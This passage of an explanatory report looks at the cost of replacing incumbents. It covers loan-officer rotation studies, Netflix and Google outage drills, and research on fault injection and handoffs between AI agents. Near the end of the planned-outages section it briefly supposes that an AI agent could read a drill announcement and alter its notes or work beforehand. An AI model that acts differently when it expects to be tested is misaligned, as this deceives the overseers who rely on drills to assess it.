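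The increases may be underestimates, because the comparison group includes loans from the 25th to the 30th month, many of which also passed to a successor. When Bhowal and colleagues compared loans that actually changed hands with loans that didn't, the gap was more than 40 points. That figure may be too large, because a farmer who pays late keeps the loan open longer, which gives the officer more time to leave.

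Their explanation is that officers shirk when two of them share responsibility for a loan. The outgoing officer chooses the borrower, and the incoming officer has to keep up with the farmer's circumstances, decide whether to offer more time and press for repayment. If the farmer doesn't pay and both officers relied on unrecorded impressions, the bank can't tell whether the first chose badly or the second neglected the loan. Each officer can expect to escape most of the blame, so each has less reason to make an effort. The problem doesn't arise when one officer handles a loan from start to finish, because the bank can judge that officer by whether the farmer pays.

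Loans might also default more often after a transfer because the new officer does not know the farmers yet, or because the farmers feel no obligation to a stranger. Bhowal and colleagues tested these explanations with officers whose transfers came late. Some stayed as long as 39 months, so they collected loans they had expected to leave behind. The farmers still dealt with the same officer, but these loans defaulted at least 15 points more often than loans the officers had always expected to collect themselves. This is good evidence that the officers took less care when they made the loans, though nobody observed their effort directly.

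The evidence against the incoming officers is weaker, as Bhowal and colleagues acknowledge. Default rates kept rising for loans made from the 27th month to the end of an officer's term, although nearly all of those loans would pass to a successor. The researchers interpret this as a sign that successors neglected the loans they had to manage longest. But outgoing officers may also have cared less as they got closer to leaving.

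Newcomers did make worse loans of their own. Default was higher on loans from the start of an officer's term than on later ones, until the next transfer approached. These early defaults add to the cost of replacing an officer. Farmers also waited 33 to 40 days longer for their next loan after repaying one that had changed hands, and that would have included farmers who were good risks.

### Hard information decides whether the threat works

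Bhowal and colleagues think the Argentine and Indian results differ because the successors had different information. Successors are a threat only if they can find a problem and prove it. The Argentine firms had financial statements and made payments along the way, so a new officer could show that the old rating had been too generous. A new branch manager in rural India could see that a farmer hadn't paid, but not whether the previous manager had asked the right questions a year earlier.

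The best evidence for this explanation comes from within the Indian bank. The bank had one useful piece of hard information that a successor could look up, which was whether a farmer had defaulted on an earlier loan. Near the end of their terms, officers became slightly less likely to lend to past defaulters even as their loans as a whole got worse, so they were careless only about what a successor could not look up.

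The contrast between the two countries is less conclusive, because the studies measured different things. In Argentina the officers' reports improved, but the firms' default rate did not change noticeably as rotation approached, so there is no sign that the officers were doing the underlying job any better. In India the loans themselves got worse. Rotation could easily have both effects in the same organization, with people admitting old mistakes while taking less care over new work. The banks also differed in their customers, loan sizes and power to collect debts.

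An invoice-processing agent would handle both kinds of information. If it pays an invoice twice, a successor can prove the mistake by matching the payments to the purchase order, but if it accepts a supplier's excuse for an odd charge, the successor may be unable to tell whether that was sensible. Software can log every document the agent read and every command it gave, so more of its work can be checked than a rural bank manager's. The firm would still want the agent to record its reasons and evidence at the time, though even a complete log doesn't settle whether a judgment call was right.

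The Indian officers neglected loans whose results would arrive after they left. For an invoice agent whose term ended in June, the comparable decisions would be those that nobody could assess until the autumn, such as approving a new supplier or agreeing to a credit note. A firm could reduce the problem by recording who made each decision and checking the results months later. This would help only where the results can be traced to one decision, which the Indian bank found hard to do.

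### Chile: what a bank loses when the officer is away

Drexler and Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, measured the harm of losing an officer who has done nothing wrong, on which the Argentine and Indian studies provide little information. They followed 187,000 borrowers from 2006 to 2008 at BancoEstado, the largest lender to small businesses in Chile. The borrowers were very small businesses with sales below $110,000 a year, and the bank had little prospect of seizing their property if they failed to pay. Officers visited them, estimated how much they could afford and often gave them advice. An average officer had 339 active clients.

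Within each branch, new clients went to whichever officer was free first, so officers who later went on leave were less likely to have unusual clients. Their clients did look like other officers' clients at the start. Drexler and Schoar compared how each client fared when the usual officer was present and absent, adjusting for changes over time that affected all clients.

In an ordinary month, a client had a 5.98 percent chance of getting a new loan. When the officer was absent, for whatever reason, this fell by 1.18 percentage points:

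1.18 / 5.98 ≈ 0.197, or about 20 percent.

For an officer with 339 clients, that is about 4 fewer loans a month out of 20.

Most of the fall came from fewer clients applying. Applications dropped by 13 percent and the approval rate by only 6 percent. Better notes for the substitute might have helped with approvals, but they would have done less for clients who preferred to wait for their usual officer or go elsewhere. The chance that a client who was up to date would miss a payment also rose by 0.87 percentage points from a base of 4.04 percent, an increase of more than a fifth.

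The loss was greatest where the bank had little hard information that a substitute could use without having met the client. During loan officers' sick leave, new lending fell most for clients with small loans and low credit scores. The drop was less than half as large for clients with high scores, and about half as large for those with bigger loans.

Losses like these may add up across a bank. Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2025), in *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk*, found that Brazilian banks with higher staff turnover had smaller buffers against losses and lower profits, and that the effects were stronger for turnover among loan officers. They studied turnover in general, not rotation rules, but a rule that moves people more often would presumably do some of the same harm.

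### Planned and unplanned absences measure different things

Drexler and Schoar also separated the absences by cause. They treated sick leaves as sudden because they focused on serious, unexpected illness. With maternity leave, the bank has months of warning. An officer who resigns usually gives a few weeks' notice and wants to stay on good terms, because Chilean loan officers work in a small market where people know each other. A dismissed officer may have time to brief a successor but little reason to do it well.

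| Reason for absence | Officers | Fall in monthly chance of a new loan | Relative to the 5.98% base | Rise in newly missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick leave | 32 | 1.19 points | 20% | 0.95 points |
| Maternity leave | 33 | 1.03 points | 17% | 0.76 points |
| Resignation | 15 | 0.67 points | 11% | 1.16 points |
| Dismissal | 26 | 1.77 points | 30% | 0.92 points |

Resignation did the least damage to lending and dismissal did the most. One would expect this order if notice and goodwill make replacement less disruptive, since resignation offers both. Drexler and Schoar also found that after a resignation, clients with small loans or low scores fared no worse than others, which suggests that the departing officers had passed on what they knew about these clients.

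But the numbers of officers are small and the estimates imprecise. A rough calculation from their margins of error suggests that two of the figures for new loans would have to differ by about 1.1 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Only dismissal and resignation differ by that much, and they barely do. Sick leave and maternity leave are practically indistinguishable. However, resignation came with the largest rise in missed payments.

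The cases also differed in ways other than notice and goodwill. Officers whom other banks want to hire are probably better than average and may leave their clients' affairs in better order. Someone who replaces an officer who resigned keeps the job permanently, while a substitute for a sick colleague will hand the clients back in a couple of months, and so has less reason to get to know them or take a chance on a doubtful application. A short substitution drill would have the same weakness, and could make a permanent replacement look more disruptive than it would be.

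Advance warning also changes what people do before the absence begins. In the month before a maternity leave, clients applied for more loans, and fewer of them borrowed from other banks. The officers seem to have arranged credit early for clients who would need it, so some of the fall in lending during the leave came from loans being made earlier. This effect was probably modest. The estimated gain in new loans was 0.58 points in the month before the leave, too small to distinguish from chance, compared with an estimated loss of 0.85 points in each of about four and a half months of leave.

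A sudden absence shows what the firm would lose if the incumbent left without warning, while a planned one shows what it would lose after people had prepared. In the formula R = H + L, notice raises the handover work, *H*, and lowers the lost output, *L*. BancoEstado's records show lost loans and missed payments but not the hours that officers spent briefing each other. They therefore measure part of *L* and leave out *H*, so they understate the total, *R*, for a well-prepared departure.

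A drill should therefore give the invoice agent only as much time to write handover notes as a real loss would allow. The firm could also run the drill with no time for notes, to measure how much they help. If the successor does nearly as badly with the notes as without them, the agent isn't writing down the right things.

Advance notice can also do harm. The Indian officers knew for years roughly when they would leave, and they took less care over loans that would outlast them. Among loans that passed to a successor, the default rate was 17 percentage points higher when the officer had left on schedule than when the bank had moved the officer early. Bhowal and colleagues don't know why the bank moved those officers early, so they treat this result as only suggestive. It still suggests a compromise, which is to tell the incumbent the date only a week or two before the change, leaving enough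 time to brief the successor but little to plan around the date. This wouldn't suit a search for fraud, for which even a week's warning may be too much.

Measurement should also continue after the incumbent returns. In the month after a sick leave ended, clients were still about one percentage point more likely than normal to newly miss a payment. After a maternity leave, clients who were already more than 60 days late were 21 percentage points more likely to go into full default. Some of these clients had presumably fallen behind during the absence, and the results took time to show. A firm that stops counting the day its regular invoice agent returns will miss supplier disputes that began under the substitute but have not yet surfaced.

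### After a dismissal, lost knowledge and bad work look alike

The 30 percent fall in lending after a dismissal is the hardest figure to interpret. The successor, lacking the old officer's knowledge, may have turned down good clients, which would be a real loss caused by the replacement. Or the old officer may have been lending to people who should never have received loans, in which case the bank was better off without that lending.

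Drexler and Schoar found several signs of bad lending by dismissed officers. Approvals fell by more than 7 points after a dismissal, a larger fall than after any other kind of absence, and by a further 10 points for the officer's long-standing clients. One would expect a successor to refuse these clients if the old officer had been renewing loans to failing clients to keep their defaults from being recorded. Successors also gave fewer new loans to clients already in default, which did not happen after sick leave, maternity leave or resignation.

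When an officer fell ill, clients became about 2 percentage points more likely to borrow elsewhere, from a base of 17 percent. Other lenders evidently wanted some of the clients BancoEstado was neglecting. Borrowing elsewhere did not increase after a dismissal, which fits the idea that the dismissed officers' clients were poor risks. However, there was no clear increase after maternity leave either, and those officers were not suspected of bad lending.

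After a dismissal, clients who were already more than 60 days behind became 12 percentage points more likely to go into full default. A hidden backlog of bad loans could explain this, but so could the loss of an officer who knew how to get these clients to pay. Some of the defaults might also have happened even if the officers had stayed, because the bank chose whom to dismiss, probably with the state of their loans in mind.

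The same ambiguity would arise if a firm replaced its invoice agent and the successor rejected far more invoices. The successor might lack the old agent's notes on which odd-looking charges are legitimate, or the old agent might have been approving charges it should have questioned. A count of rejected invoices can't distinguish between the two, and if the firm adds every rejection to the replacement cost, it will treat the discovery of bad work as a reason to keep the agent that did it. The firm could instead arrange for a judgment from somebody with no stake in either agent's record, which the other Chilean banks provided by accident. A clerk could check a sample of the disputed invoices with the suppliers and the warehouse, without knowing which agent had approved which. The successor's mistaken rejections belong in the replacement cost, while finding the old agent's mistaken approvals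 is a benefit of the exercise.

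## Planned outages at Netflix and Google

BancoEstado's records showed what its loan officers were worth only because some fell ill or left. Instead of waiting for such accidents, some software companies switch off parts of their working systems to find out what depends on each part while they can still switch it back on. This is a form of *fault injection*, the practice of deliberately causing a failure in a system to observe how it responds. Netflix and Google have published detailed accounts of how they do it.

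### Chaos Monkey

Netflix rents computers from Amazon to run search, ratings, recommendations and everything else in its service except the video streams. Rented computers can disappear without warning, and in the early days this sometimes left subscribers without service in the middle of the night. Netflix therefore wrote a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down randomly chosen computers while they are doing live work. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) explains that the program runs only during working hours, so that engineers can respond quickly if a service fails.

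The IEEE Computer Society quotes the engineers' account of one server that Chaos Monkey shut down. The server kept some of Netflix's network address settings synchronized, and somebody had adjusted it by hand. Amazon supplied a new server without those adjustments, which caused an incident. The machine was easy to replace, but Netflix had come to depend on a few manual changes to it, much as a firm might depend on an invoice agent's private notes.

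Chaos Monkey also changed what engineers built. It may shut down any computer on any weekday, so a service that needs one particular computer will soon fail, probably while its designer still remembers how it works. By 2017, according to Basiri and colleagues, all Netflix engineers routinely designed their services to survive the loss of a computer. A typical service stops waiting for an answer after a set time and tries another server. If that fails too, it falls back on something simpler, such as a list of popular titles instead of personal recommendations.

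### How engineers turn an outage into an experiment

Netflix's engineers call their general method *chaos engineering*. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short public statement of the method, describes four steps:

1. Choose a measurable output that shows the system is working normally.
2. Predict that this output will stay normal both in a group that suffers a failure and in a control group that doesn't.
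3. Cause a realistic failure, such as a crashed server or a broken network connection.
4. Look for a difference between the groups, which would disprove the prediction.

Netflix's main output is the number of people who start a video each second. It rises and falls predictably over the day, so engineers can recognize an unusual drop. They also track internal measures such as processor load, but those don't show directly whether customers can watch anything.

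*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of the Netflix service that records where each viewer stopped watching. If the service fails, viewers should be inconvenienced but still able to watch videos. To test this, Netflix's software picks 1 percent of users at random and makes all their requests to the service fail. It picks another 1 percent as a control group and gives each group its own small set of servers. If about as many people start videos in both groups, the result is consistent with the prediction.

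The economists who studied loan officers had to look for absences unrelated to the quality of the loans. Netflix avoids that problem by choosing at random who experiences the failure. A firm could similarly send a random tenth of its invoices to a successor while the regular agent handles the rest. This would work well for comparing the two agents' accuracy, but it would be poor at revealing hidden dependence because the regular agent would still be there to do any work that nobody had listed.

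Chaos engineers prefer to experiment on the live system because a test copy never reproduces it completely. They also repeat the experiments because each change to the system makes earlier results less reliable, and Netflix's engineers were making hundreds of changes a day. Chaos Monkey ran throughout the working week. About once a month, a larger exercise called Chaos Kong simulated the loss of one of the three Amazon regions where Netflix rented computers. Netflix couldn't switch off a region, so it redirected customers' requests to the other two.

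### Damage limits and stopping rules

The statement of principles makes engineers responsible for containing harm to customers. Netflix's automated experiments ran only from 9 to 5 on weekdays. Together they could affect at most 5 percent of the traffic in any region, and none could run while Netflix was moving customers away from a region that was having problems. The software also stopped an experiment early if it detected too much harm to customers.

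An automatic stop needs recent data. Netflix's usual monitoring data was about five minutes old, so the engineers built a faster feed that counted successful and failed video starts every second. They also had difficulty deciding when an experiment should stop. Errors were normally rare, so one faulty television that kept retrying could make a harmless experiment look dangerous. The engineers had to raise the error threshold substantially, which presumably allowed a harmful experiment to do more harm before it stopped.

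Limiting the damage an experiment can do also limits which failures it can detect. For example, a failure that affects only a rare brand of television will barely change the total number of video starts. Netflix could have put more owners of rare devices into its experiments, but was reluctant to expose them to more risk. The software that generated experiments automatically also skipped any that it rated unsafe, such as cutting off a service that had no fallback.

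An experiment also tests only the failure that engineers thought to cause. In one case, they made a service return errors, and the rest of the system coped well. In a later real incident, the service's computers were missing from the directory that other programs used to find them, which the experiment had not tested.

### The lock service that failed too rarely

Chubby is a service that helps programs on thousands of Google's computers coordinate. When a database has several copies, for example, one has to be in charge. The copies request a "lock" from Chubby, and the one that gets it takes charge. Google's programs also came to use Chubby as a directory for finding one another.

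Google's developers tended to assume that Chubby would always be available. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, a 2006 paper on its design, describes a system of several hundred machines that began a recovery lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby switched to a new main server. In one typical installation, such a switch took 14 seconds. A sample totaling 700 days of operation across several installations contained 61 outages, but 52 of them lasted less than 30 seconds and had little effect on most programs. The other nine were more serious, but an installation had one only about every 78 days on average.

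The "global" installation was even more reliable, because it kept five copies of its data in widely separated parts of the world. At first, Google's Chubby team tried to prevent overreliance on Chubby by reviewing other teams' plans, supplying software that protected programs from short outages, and using the review of each real outage to make programs less sensitive to the next one.

These measures evidently weren't enough. Marc Alvidrez, a Google engineer, writes in the company's book *Site Reliability Engineering* that when global Chubby failed, other services failed too, often in ways that users noticed. But it failed so rarely that the owners of other services kept adding dependencies on it, as if it would never go down.

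Google's reliability engineers decided that Chubby should meet its availability target without greatly exceeding it. If real failures in a quarter have not brought availability below the target, they take Chubby down on purpose. A team that has added an unreasonable dependency on Chubby finds out soon afterward, while the change is still fairly easy to undo.

The general lesson in *Service Level Objectives*, the Google book chapter that contains this story, is that people rely on the performance they actually get, even if the provider has promised much less. The same could happen with an invoice agent that has worked perfectly for a year. Nobody has promised that it will always be available, but staff have had no reason to keep another way of paying suppliers.

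Google had similar trouble with a group of servers meant only for testing. Ross and Rensin (2017), in *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my*, explain that these servers could be down for 48 hours before the support team had to think about fixing them. But experimental services that ran through them gradually became critical, and a few hours of downtime caused "widespread consternation." Now the servers' owners send out a warning once a quarter and then block almost every service that uses them. They lift the block after several hours, or sooner if a major problem appears. Afterward, the owners get a list of the services that were using the servers improperly and help move those services elsewhere. A firm would want a similar list from a substitution drill, because it shows who has to change something before the incumbent can safely leave.

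### An availability target as a budget for drills

Google calls the amount of failure that a target allows an *error budget*. Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017), in *The Calculus of Service Availability*, define it as 1 minus the target. For a service that aims to be available 99.99 percent of the time, the budget is 0.01 percent, or about 53 minutes a year. Over a 90-day quarter, it is

90 × 24 × 60 × 0.0001 = 12.96, or about 13 minutes.

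If real faults have caused 4 minutes of downtime by the end of the quarter, engineers can take the service down for another 9 and still meet the target. No drill is needed if real faults have caused all 13 minutes, because other teams have already had their practice. A 99.9 percent target would allow about 130 minutes of downtime per quarter.

The same arithmetic shows why an unnoticed dependency is dangerous. Suppose a service has an availability target of 99.99 percent and can't work without five others that have the same target. Each of the five can be down for 53 minutes a year and still meet its target, but together they could take the service down for more than four hours. Google's rule of thumb is that a service's critical dependencies should be down at most a tenth as much as the service itself may be.

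A budget in minutes suits a service that is either working or not. When a firm temporarily replaces its invoice agent, the successor still pays invoices, but less well, so the firm should set the budget in late or mistaken payments. Suppose the firm handles 6,000 invoices a quarter and accepts that 1 percent, or 60, will be late. If 20 would be late anyway, a drill may add 40. A successor that causes 10 extra late payments a day would use up those 40 in four days, so the firm would need a larger budget for a two-week drill.

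### Google's disaster tests

Google also runs much larger exercises through its Disaster Recovery Testing program (DiRT), which its reliability engineers founded in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an account from inside the company, describes an annual multi-day event in which engineers cause failures in live systems. They also bar key staff, experts and leaders from helping, to see whether everyone else can manage without them.

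Kripa Krishnan, who ran the program, describes one kind of exercise in *Learning to Embrace Failure* (Robbins, Krishnan and colleagues), a discussion with engineers from other companies. An entire team is out of contact for 72 hours, and other teams have to work around it. Staff usually know three to four months ahead which week or month the event will fall in, but not exactly when it will start.

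One exercise simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The testers took down a nearby data center, so some teams moved their services to the workstations in their offices. But the testers had also disconnected headquarters. The outage also broke the login system, which locked most teams out of their workstations.

The software that tracked approvals for internal business moved successfully to another site, but everyone who could give the important approvals or appoint new approvers was in Mountain View. A test of the software alone would have missed this problem.

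Other tests showed that written plans can be useless if nobody has practiced them. During a simulated power failure, staff at a data center had to buy a large amount of diesel for its generators without the usual approvers. Google had an emergency spending procedure, but the staff didn't know where to find it, and one employee offered to put a six-figure bill on a personal credit card. In the first DiRT exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. More than 100 people did so the next time, and Google discovered that the call could hold only 40.

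These exercises occupy hundreds of engineers for several days, and even 200 people for three days would be 600 days of work. They have also caused accidental outages and some lost revenue. In one test, Google shut down the building that housed its paging system. When the test ended, thousands of delayed alerts went out at once, and nobody could tell which were real. To limit such harm, every test needs a plan for reversing it, and experts in a central command center can step in.

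Google exempts services it already knows would fail a test, but counts them as having failed. This is sensible for finding hidden dependence, since an outage would reveal little about a weakness everyone already understands. The exemption would work less well for measuring replacement cost, as would Zavoina's exemption from mandatory leave.

### Removing one colleague for a day

In *Chaos Engineering for People Systems* (2019), Dave Rensin, a senior engineering director at Google, describes a smaller exercise he used with his own teams, called the "Wheel of Staycation". Once a week, the team picks a random member, who comes to work but spends the day on a personal project and answers no questions about anything else. A colleague acting as proctor can end the exercise if the team needs that person too badly.

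The purpose is to find knowledge that only one person has. Rensin thinks ordinary vacations are a poor test because responsible people prepare for them by writing notes and warning their colleagues. When the wheel picked him, his absence had almost no effect. He concluded that the team no longer needed him, chose a successor and moved to another part of the business.

In another exercise, about a fifth of the team must wait at least an hour before answering any message for a working week. Rensin warns that a team trying this for the first time will be lucky to last two days. A firm could similarly test its dependence on an AI agent by delaying the agent's answers before trying to work without it.

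A single day is too short to find everything. In a team of ten, each person is absent about once every ten weeks. If someone has a task that falls on one working day a month, each absence has roughly a 1 in 21 chance of falling on that day, so the exercise would catch the task about once every four years on average.

### The evidence for planned outages

Most of this evidence comes from engineers who designed or ran the exercises. They had good access to the facts but also reason to think the work worthwhile. Their reports of specific problems are convincing, because a team that can't log in during a test does have a problem. It is harder to say how many later outages the tests prevented.

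Netflix's control groups can show what a particular failure does to viewers, but they can't show whether years of such experiments made the service more reliable. To test that, Netflix would have had to run the experiments on a random selection of services, then compare later outages in those services with outages in the rest. Basiri and colleagues report only that the automated experiments revealed "several cases" of badly set waiting times and of services that were more critical than their owners had intended. The engineers found some problems before running any experiment, by comparing the settings of different programs. A firm should probably try a cheap check like this before it pays for a drill.

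Krishnan says that problems which caused serious failures in one Google exercise were easy to resolve when the company tested them again two or three years later. This suggests that the repairs worked, but people may also have remembered the earlier test. A real disaster is a better check. Krishnan told Network Computing that Hurricane Sandy "corrected a lot of our assumptions", even though Google had been running its exercises for years.

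*Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of work on chaos engineering, found relatively few sources that covered running experiments on live systems, although this is one of the method's main principles. Even at Netflix, only a few teams regularly used the experiment software when the company first offered it to them, so the engineers who had built it began running experiments for everyone.

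### Servers don't prepare for the test

The main difference between these outages and bank leave is that a server runs the same way whether or not Chaos Monkey is about to shut it down, whereas an embezzler who expects to be away may hide evidence first. Surprise therefore matters much less for the outages.

The people who look after the servers do prepare for outages, and software companies usually want them to. Jesse Robbins, who designed Amazon's disaster exercises, told staff a few months ahead that a data center would go down, though not which one or exactly when. He expected them to use the time to remove weaknesses. But he also wanted the failure to be realistic enough to expose special emergency systems that some administrators kept and the rest of the company didn't know about, so some surprise was useful.

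Fear of blame made the Argentine loan officers more honest, but teams at Google were more reluctant to join the disaster tests if earlier outages had led to a search for someone to punish. A firm that uses the same exercise to catch misconduct and find weaknesses may therefore get less help from the people who know where the weaknesses are.

An AI agent may be more like the bank employee than the server, because it can read a message announcing a drill and change its notes or its work before the date. A firm that borrows Netflix's methods should at least keep the drill schedule out of any files and mailboxes the agent can open.

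## Fault injection and model swaps in systems of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test AI agents much as Netflix tests its servers, by causing failures on purpose. In most experiments, they damage something the agent relies on, such as the replies from its language model, and see whether it still finishes the task. In a few, they shut down the agent itself or give its unfinished work to another model. Developers also have to change models whenever a supplier retires one, so some evidence comes from software in everyday use.

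### Damaged replies and failing tools

An agent usually reaches its language model over the internet, so a reply can arrive late, incomplete or not at all. AgentChaos, a tool by Gou Tan and colleagues, creates such faults by intercepting replies before they reach the agent. It can inject six basic faults: a server error, a timeout, an empty reply, a reply cut off at 30 percent of its length, garbled characters and the wrong format. Each fault can affect either the text of a reply or its instructions to a tool, and can occur once, in the first three calls, at random in 30 percent of calls, or in every call. That makes 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 tests, and another 17 combine faults or vary when they occur.

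The developers ran five agent systems with four language models and published the results on the AgentChaos website, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*. MapCoder, in which a planner passes work to a coder and then to a debugger, was the worst affected. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, its success rate on a set of short programming problems fell by an average of 49 percentage points across the faults. Three other systems, whose agents debate or revise each other's work, lost 18 to 24 points.

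Replies that were cut off partway through did the most damage. They can look complete, so the next agent builds on them, and AgentChaos reports that existing methods of diagnosis identified them only 4.3 percent of the time. Server errors were more obvious but less harmful, since most systems simply try again. *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern in five agents given faulty tools. The agents passed about nine tests in ten when a tool failed outright, but only about half when it returned bad data. A successor with incomplete notes can also fail without an obvious error, so the firm has to check the successor's work as well as whether it is running.

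AgentChaos tested four systems with four models. MapCoder did worst with every model, but the other three systems changed rank with the model. The debate system was the second most fragile with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the most robust with GPT-5.2. These results only partly support the paper's claim that the systems rank in the same order with every model, from which it concludes that a system's design determines its robustness and the choice of model does not. A firm that changes models should therefore repeat its fault tests.

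*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o, both old models by 2026. A program checked whether the right booking or order existed at the end. When 15 to 20 percent of tool calls went wrong, reliability fell by 7.5 percent for a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, and by 10 percent for one that also reflects on its mistakes. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the other from 35 of 52, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

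Rewording the requests lowered the success rate about as much as breaking the tools did. The rate fell from 96.9 to 88.1 percent when Gupta paraphrased the requests and added irrelevant details or corrections. This matters for replacement because a successor receives requests that people have learned to word for its predecessor.

Some related work focuses on diagnosing failures. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides records of 275 runs, with and without known faults, for testing diagnostic methods. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a program that can delay a message between agents and log the delay. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) examines which damaged messages cause unnoticed failures. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its faults on incidents in 1,774 software projects and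 concludes that larger models do not tolerate them better. Amazon Web Services already advises customers to run such tests on their agents at least once a month, in *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*.

### Shutting down agents in the middle of a task

*MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) comes closer to a substitution drill. Its system divides a task among several agents and gives each one a written role listing its responsibilities, tools, inputs and required outputs. A monitoring program watches each agent. If an agent doesn't answer in time, or its work repeatedly fails review by other agents, a separate "meta-agent" creates a new agent for the role.

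Lee and colleagues randomly shut down agents during four kinds of task. They compared MA-Mesh with an earlier system, C+I, which has agents challenge and inspect one another's work but does not replace agents that stop. The table gives the percentage of tasks each system completed correctly.

| Task | MA-Mesh, normal | MA-Mesh, agents shut down | C+I, normal | C+I, agents shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
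| Desktop-style programs | 75 | 71 | 68 | 4 |
| Web applications | 60 | 54 | 45 | 6 |
| Questions that require tools | 33 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 68 | 62 | 65 | 35 |

Replacing agents lowered MA-Mesh's score by only 3 to 6 points. Even when the researchers raised the shutdown rate to 60 percent, MA-Mesh still completed 68 percent of the desktop-style programs. A harsher test on web applications combined shutdowns with corrupted prompts and messages. Accuracy in that test was 50 percent with replacement and 4 percent without it.

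These are good results for a system that has to survive crashes, but the replacements had an easy job. Each was a new copy of the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, and its written role contained nearly everything it needed to know. Runs averaged about four and a half minutes, so the lost agent had little time to learn anything its replacement didn't know. The monitoring programs noticed every shutdown, since a stopped agent doesn't answer, but they missed between 6 and 19 percent of cases where an agent kept working from a corrupted prompt. Lee and colleagues assume that the monitors and the meta-agent never fail themselves.

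### Taking over another agent's unfinished work

A successor usually has to continue work that another agent began. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured the burden this creates. They gave an agent running on the model Qwen 75 real software problems and interrupted it at fixed points, such as after its first edit or its first test result. This produced 181 half-finished jobs. A successor then received the files alone, the files with a full log of Qwen's actions, or the files with one of two kinds of notes.

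A second copy of Qwen given only the files needed a median of 99 recorded actions and results to finish. It needed 41 with the full log and 53 or 55 with notes. The share of problems it solved changed much less, from 46 percent with the files alone to between 51 and 53 percent with more information. When a different model, Devstral, took over, the log cut the median from 175 to 73 and raised the share solved from 34 to 49 percent. A firm that counted only finished tasks would miss most of the extra work caused by a poor handover between copies of Qwen, because the successor often succeeded after redoing work. This extra work is part of the handover work, *H*.

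A replacement agent can fail even when it has the information it needs. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), Li, Maeda and colleagues had six models continue work that GPT-5 had begun on 739 artificial tasks. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 45 percent of tasks when it received the most recent messages, 52 percent with an organized record of the same length, and 58 percent with the full history. When the researchers told it the correct state of the work, it reached 85 percent. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in working out from the history what was already settled and what was still to do.

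In some of these tasks, GPT-5 had already updated a customer's address. The organized record clearly showed the finished update in 19 of them, yet 2 of the 114 continuations, both in the same task, made it again. Repeating an address change is harmless, but an invoice agent's successor could repeat a payment, so the firm would want to check every payment in progress at the changeover.

Successors can also inherit bad work. In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through long programming tasks. Kimi K3, a strong model, solved 73 percent of the tasks by itself. When it took over from a small Qwen model three-quarters of the way through the small model's usual run, it solved 37 percent if given the whole conversation and 50 percent if given the history in a file it could consult, so it would have done better to start again. GPT-5.6 Sol lost almost nothing in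 the same position if it had the file. Kimi K3 could also hand over to the small model at 45 percent of its own run with hardly any loss, and the task then cost 61.5 percent less.

Choi and colleagues also found that a strong model did better with a summary of a weaker model's work than with the full history, though still worse than with its own work. A poor result after a swap can therefore be due to the incumbent's work, as it may have been when BancoEstado dismissed loan officers. To tell whether the incumbent or the successor caused the poor result, a firm could have the successor do some jobs from the beginning.

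Li, Jiang and colleagues also tried letting the strong model decide when to hand over control. They described the signs that a task was ready to hand over and told the model to act when those signs appeared. GPT-5.6 Sol handed over in all 113 tasks, GLM-5.3 in 6 and Kimi K3 in none. The models may have judged readiness differently, but a firm that wants a drill to happen should set the date itself.

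### What gets lost when agents write notes for each other

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) provides the best evidence on handover notes. Liu built 56 small text games, each with hidden rules simple enough to explain in 300 characters. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In a second, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters. All six models learned less with notes, losing 19 to 48 percent of what the single agent gained from experience.

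Liu then changed one part of the handover at a time. These are the scores of GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where it lost most, averaged over the last four rounds:

| Who plays, and with what information | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| One agent that remembers every round | 4.24 |
| A new agent each round, with the full record | 4.29 |
| A new agent each round, with a note written from the full record | 3.47 |
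| A new agent each round, with a note written from the last note and one round | 1.65 |

The total loss is 4.24 − 1.65 = 2.59 points. None of it comes from changing the agent. Shortening the full record to a note loses 4.29 − 3.47 = 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous note loses another 3.47 − 1.65 = 1.82 points, or 70 percent of the total.

Liu attributes this to some rules becoming visible only over several rounds. An agent that has seen one round doesn't know which odd event matters, so it leaves the event out of its notes, and the next agent can't compare it with its own experience. Asking the writer to list evidence or open questions made little difference. Longer notes helped, probably because they had room for unexplained observations. An invoice agent that keeps summarizing its own summaries could similarly lose a pattern that appears only at the end of each quarter.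 Keeping the original invoices and messages, and writing each new summary from them, would avoid most of this loss.

Liu's successor agents were always copies of the same model, so the finding that replacing an agent causes no loss may not apply to replacing the model. Evidence on changing models is mixed. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents did better with another model's memories than with none, but best with their own. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), which covered 40 tasks, the choice of model to write the agent's instructions made no significant difference, but running the agent on a larger model raised success by up to 27 points.

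Replacing the software that searches an agent's memory can also cause problems. Goyal and Ray replaced the component that turns stored text into numbers for searching. Accuracy rose by 11.9 points when they converted the whole memory with the new component, but by only 5 points when they converted half. Some developers now design memory to outlast the model. The system in *MIGRO* (2026), for example, lets a new model read its predecessor's memory and add to it.

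### Model swaps in everyday software

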